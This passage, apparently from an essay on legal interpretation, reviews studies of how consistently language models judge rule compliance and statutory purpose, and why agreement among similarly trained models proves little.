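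Other studies support the finding that disagreement often comes from the text. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Their agreement was moderate (κ = 0.42), and most disputes arose because the models interpreted its principles differently, not because they had overlooked something. *SpecEval* (2025) cautions that κ can look low simply because most responses comply. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that detailed definitions, combined with panels of models, reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. Most remaining disputes were about ambiguous cases in which more than one provision applied.

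Models also tend to disagree about the texts that people disagree about. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human annotators. In its more reliable datasets, average agreement between a model and a person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) concludes, as a legal realist might, that different methods of applying the same principles can give different results without any of the methods being wrong, because the principles leave part of the decision to whoever applies them.

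In their main experiments, He and colleagues also tested each rule alone. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that models' verdicts when they applied a whole set of rules were inconsistent with their verdicts when they applied the same rules separately. Agreement on each provision of a statute therefore might not carry over to the statute as a whole.

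### Agreement about what a law is for

In all of these studies, the question is whether somebody complied with a rule, not what the rule is for. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), models applied rules whose text and purpose conflict, but the researchers supplied the purpose, as they did in the experiments on people.

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) comes closest to testing purpose. It compared six models' reasoning about 15 changes to Romanian law with the official statements of reasons for those changes. Each model answered five times, and other models rated from 1 to 5 how closely the answers matched the official reasons. Three models averaged about 4.6, and the other three between 3.75 and 4.00.

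An official statement of reasons is a better standard than a patch because it comes from the people who proposed the law rather than from a later authority. But it may give only the most presentable reason, and legislators can vote for a bill without sharing that reason. The ratings also measure how close each model came to the statement, not whether the models agreed about the law's purpose. Two models could both score 4 and still disagree about a manoeuvre the statement never mentioned.

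*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tests whether interpreters can recover what the parties to a legal text actually intended. It cites the objection that interpretation has no ground truth, unlike a routine task with a checkable answer. Evidence of the parties' intent can answer that objection in a particular case, if they had an intent on the disputed point.

### What similar models can prove by agreeing

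Suppose that each of five models is right 80 per cent of the time about whether B defeats the subsidy's purpose, and that yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If the models' errors are independent, each yes multiplies the odds by four, so a unanimous yes makes the odds 1,024 to 1. If all five learned their answer from the same sources, the last four answers add nothing and the odds are only 4 to 1. For models trained on much the same text, the odds are presumably in between.

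One model's consistency can be misleading, as the equality rule in He and colleagues' study shows. The five models disagreed about this rule in more than 85 per cent of conversations. But when one of them applied all 56 rules under the 12 methods of interpretation, the equality rule caused the least disagreement. Anyone who had consulted only that model would have thought the rule unusually clear. SocioHack has a related weakness. Gemini-3-flash simulated the outcomes, wrote the new patches and judged the matches, so if it misinterprets a regulation, the error could affect all three.

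The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) finds that an American judge, Kevin Newsom, made the same assumption when he asked a language model about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The model's answer was, without qualification, that installing an in-ground trampoline can be landscaping, but other prompts produced the opposite answer. Like human readers, five models could also agree on a purpose that the legislature never had.

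We also can't assume that ordinary readers would agree with models when the models agree with each other. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' judgments of ordinary meaning varied with their size, their family and the phrasing of the question, and correlated poorly with human judgments.

Disagreement between models with similar training is often more informative than agreement, because their training should push them towards the same answer. If they differ about whether B defeats the subsidy's purpose, and keep differing when the question is reworded, the text probably doesn't settle the matter.

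Old statutes raise a further difficulty, because a current model's training text usually covers what happened later. The model may classify a manoeuvre as a loophole because that text reports that a legislature closed it. Researchers could avoid this by training models only on text from before the manoeuvre became known. They would then give the models the statute and its legislative record, and ask what the statute was for before describing the manoeuvre to them. If models trained on different collections of text then ranked the manoeuvre below the alternative, that would be good evidence that a careful reader at the time could have reached the same verdict.
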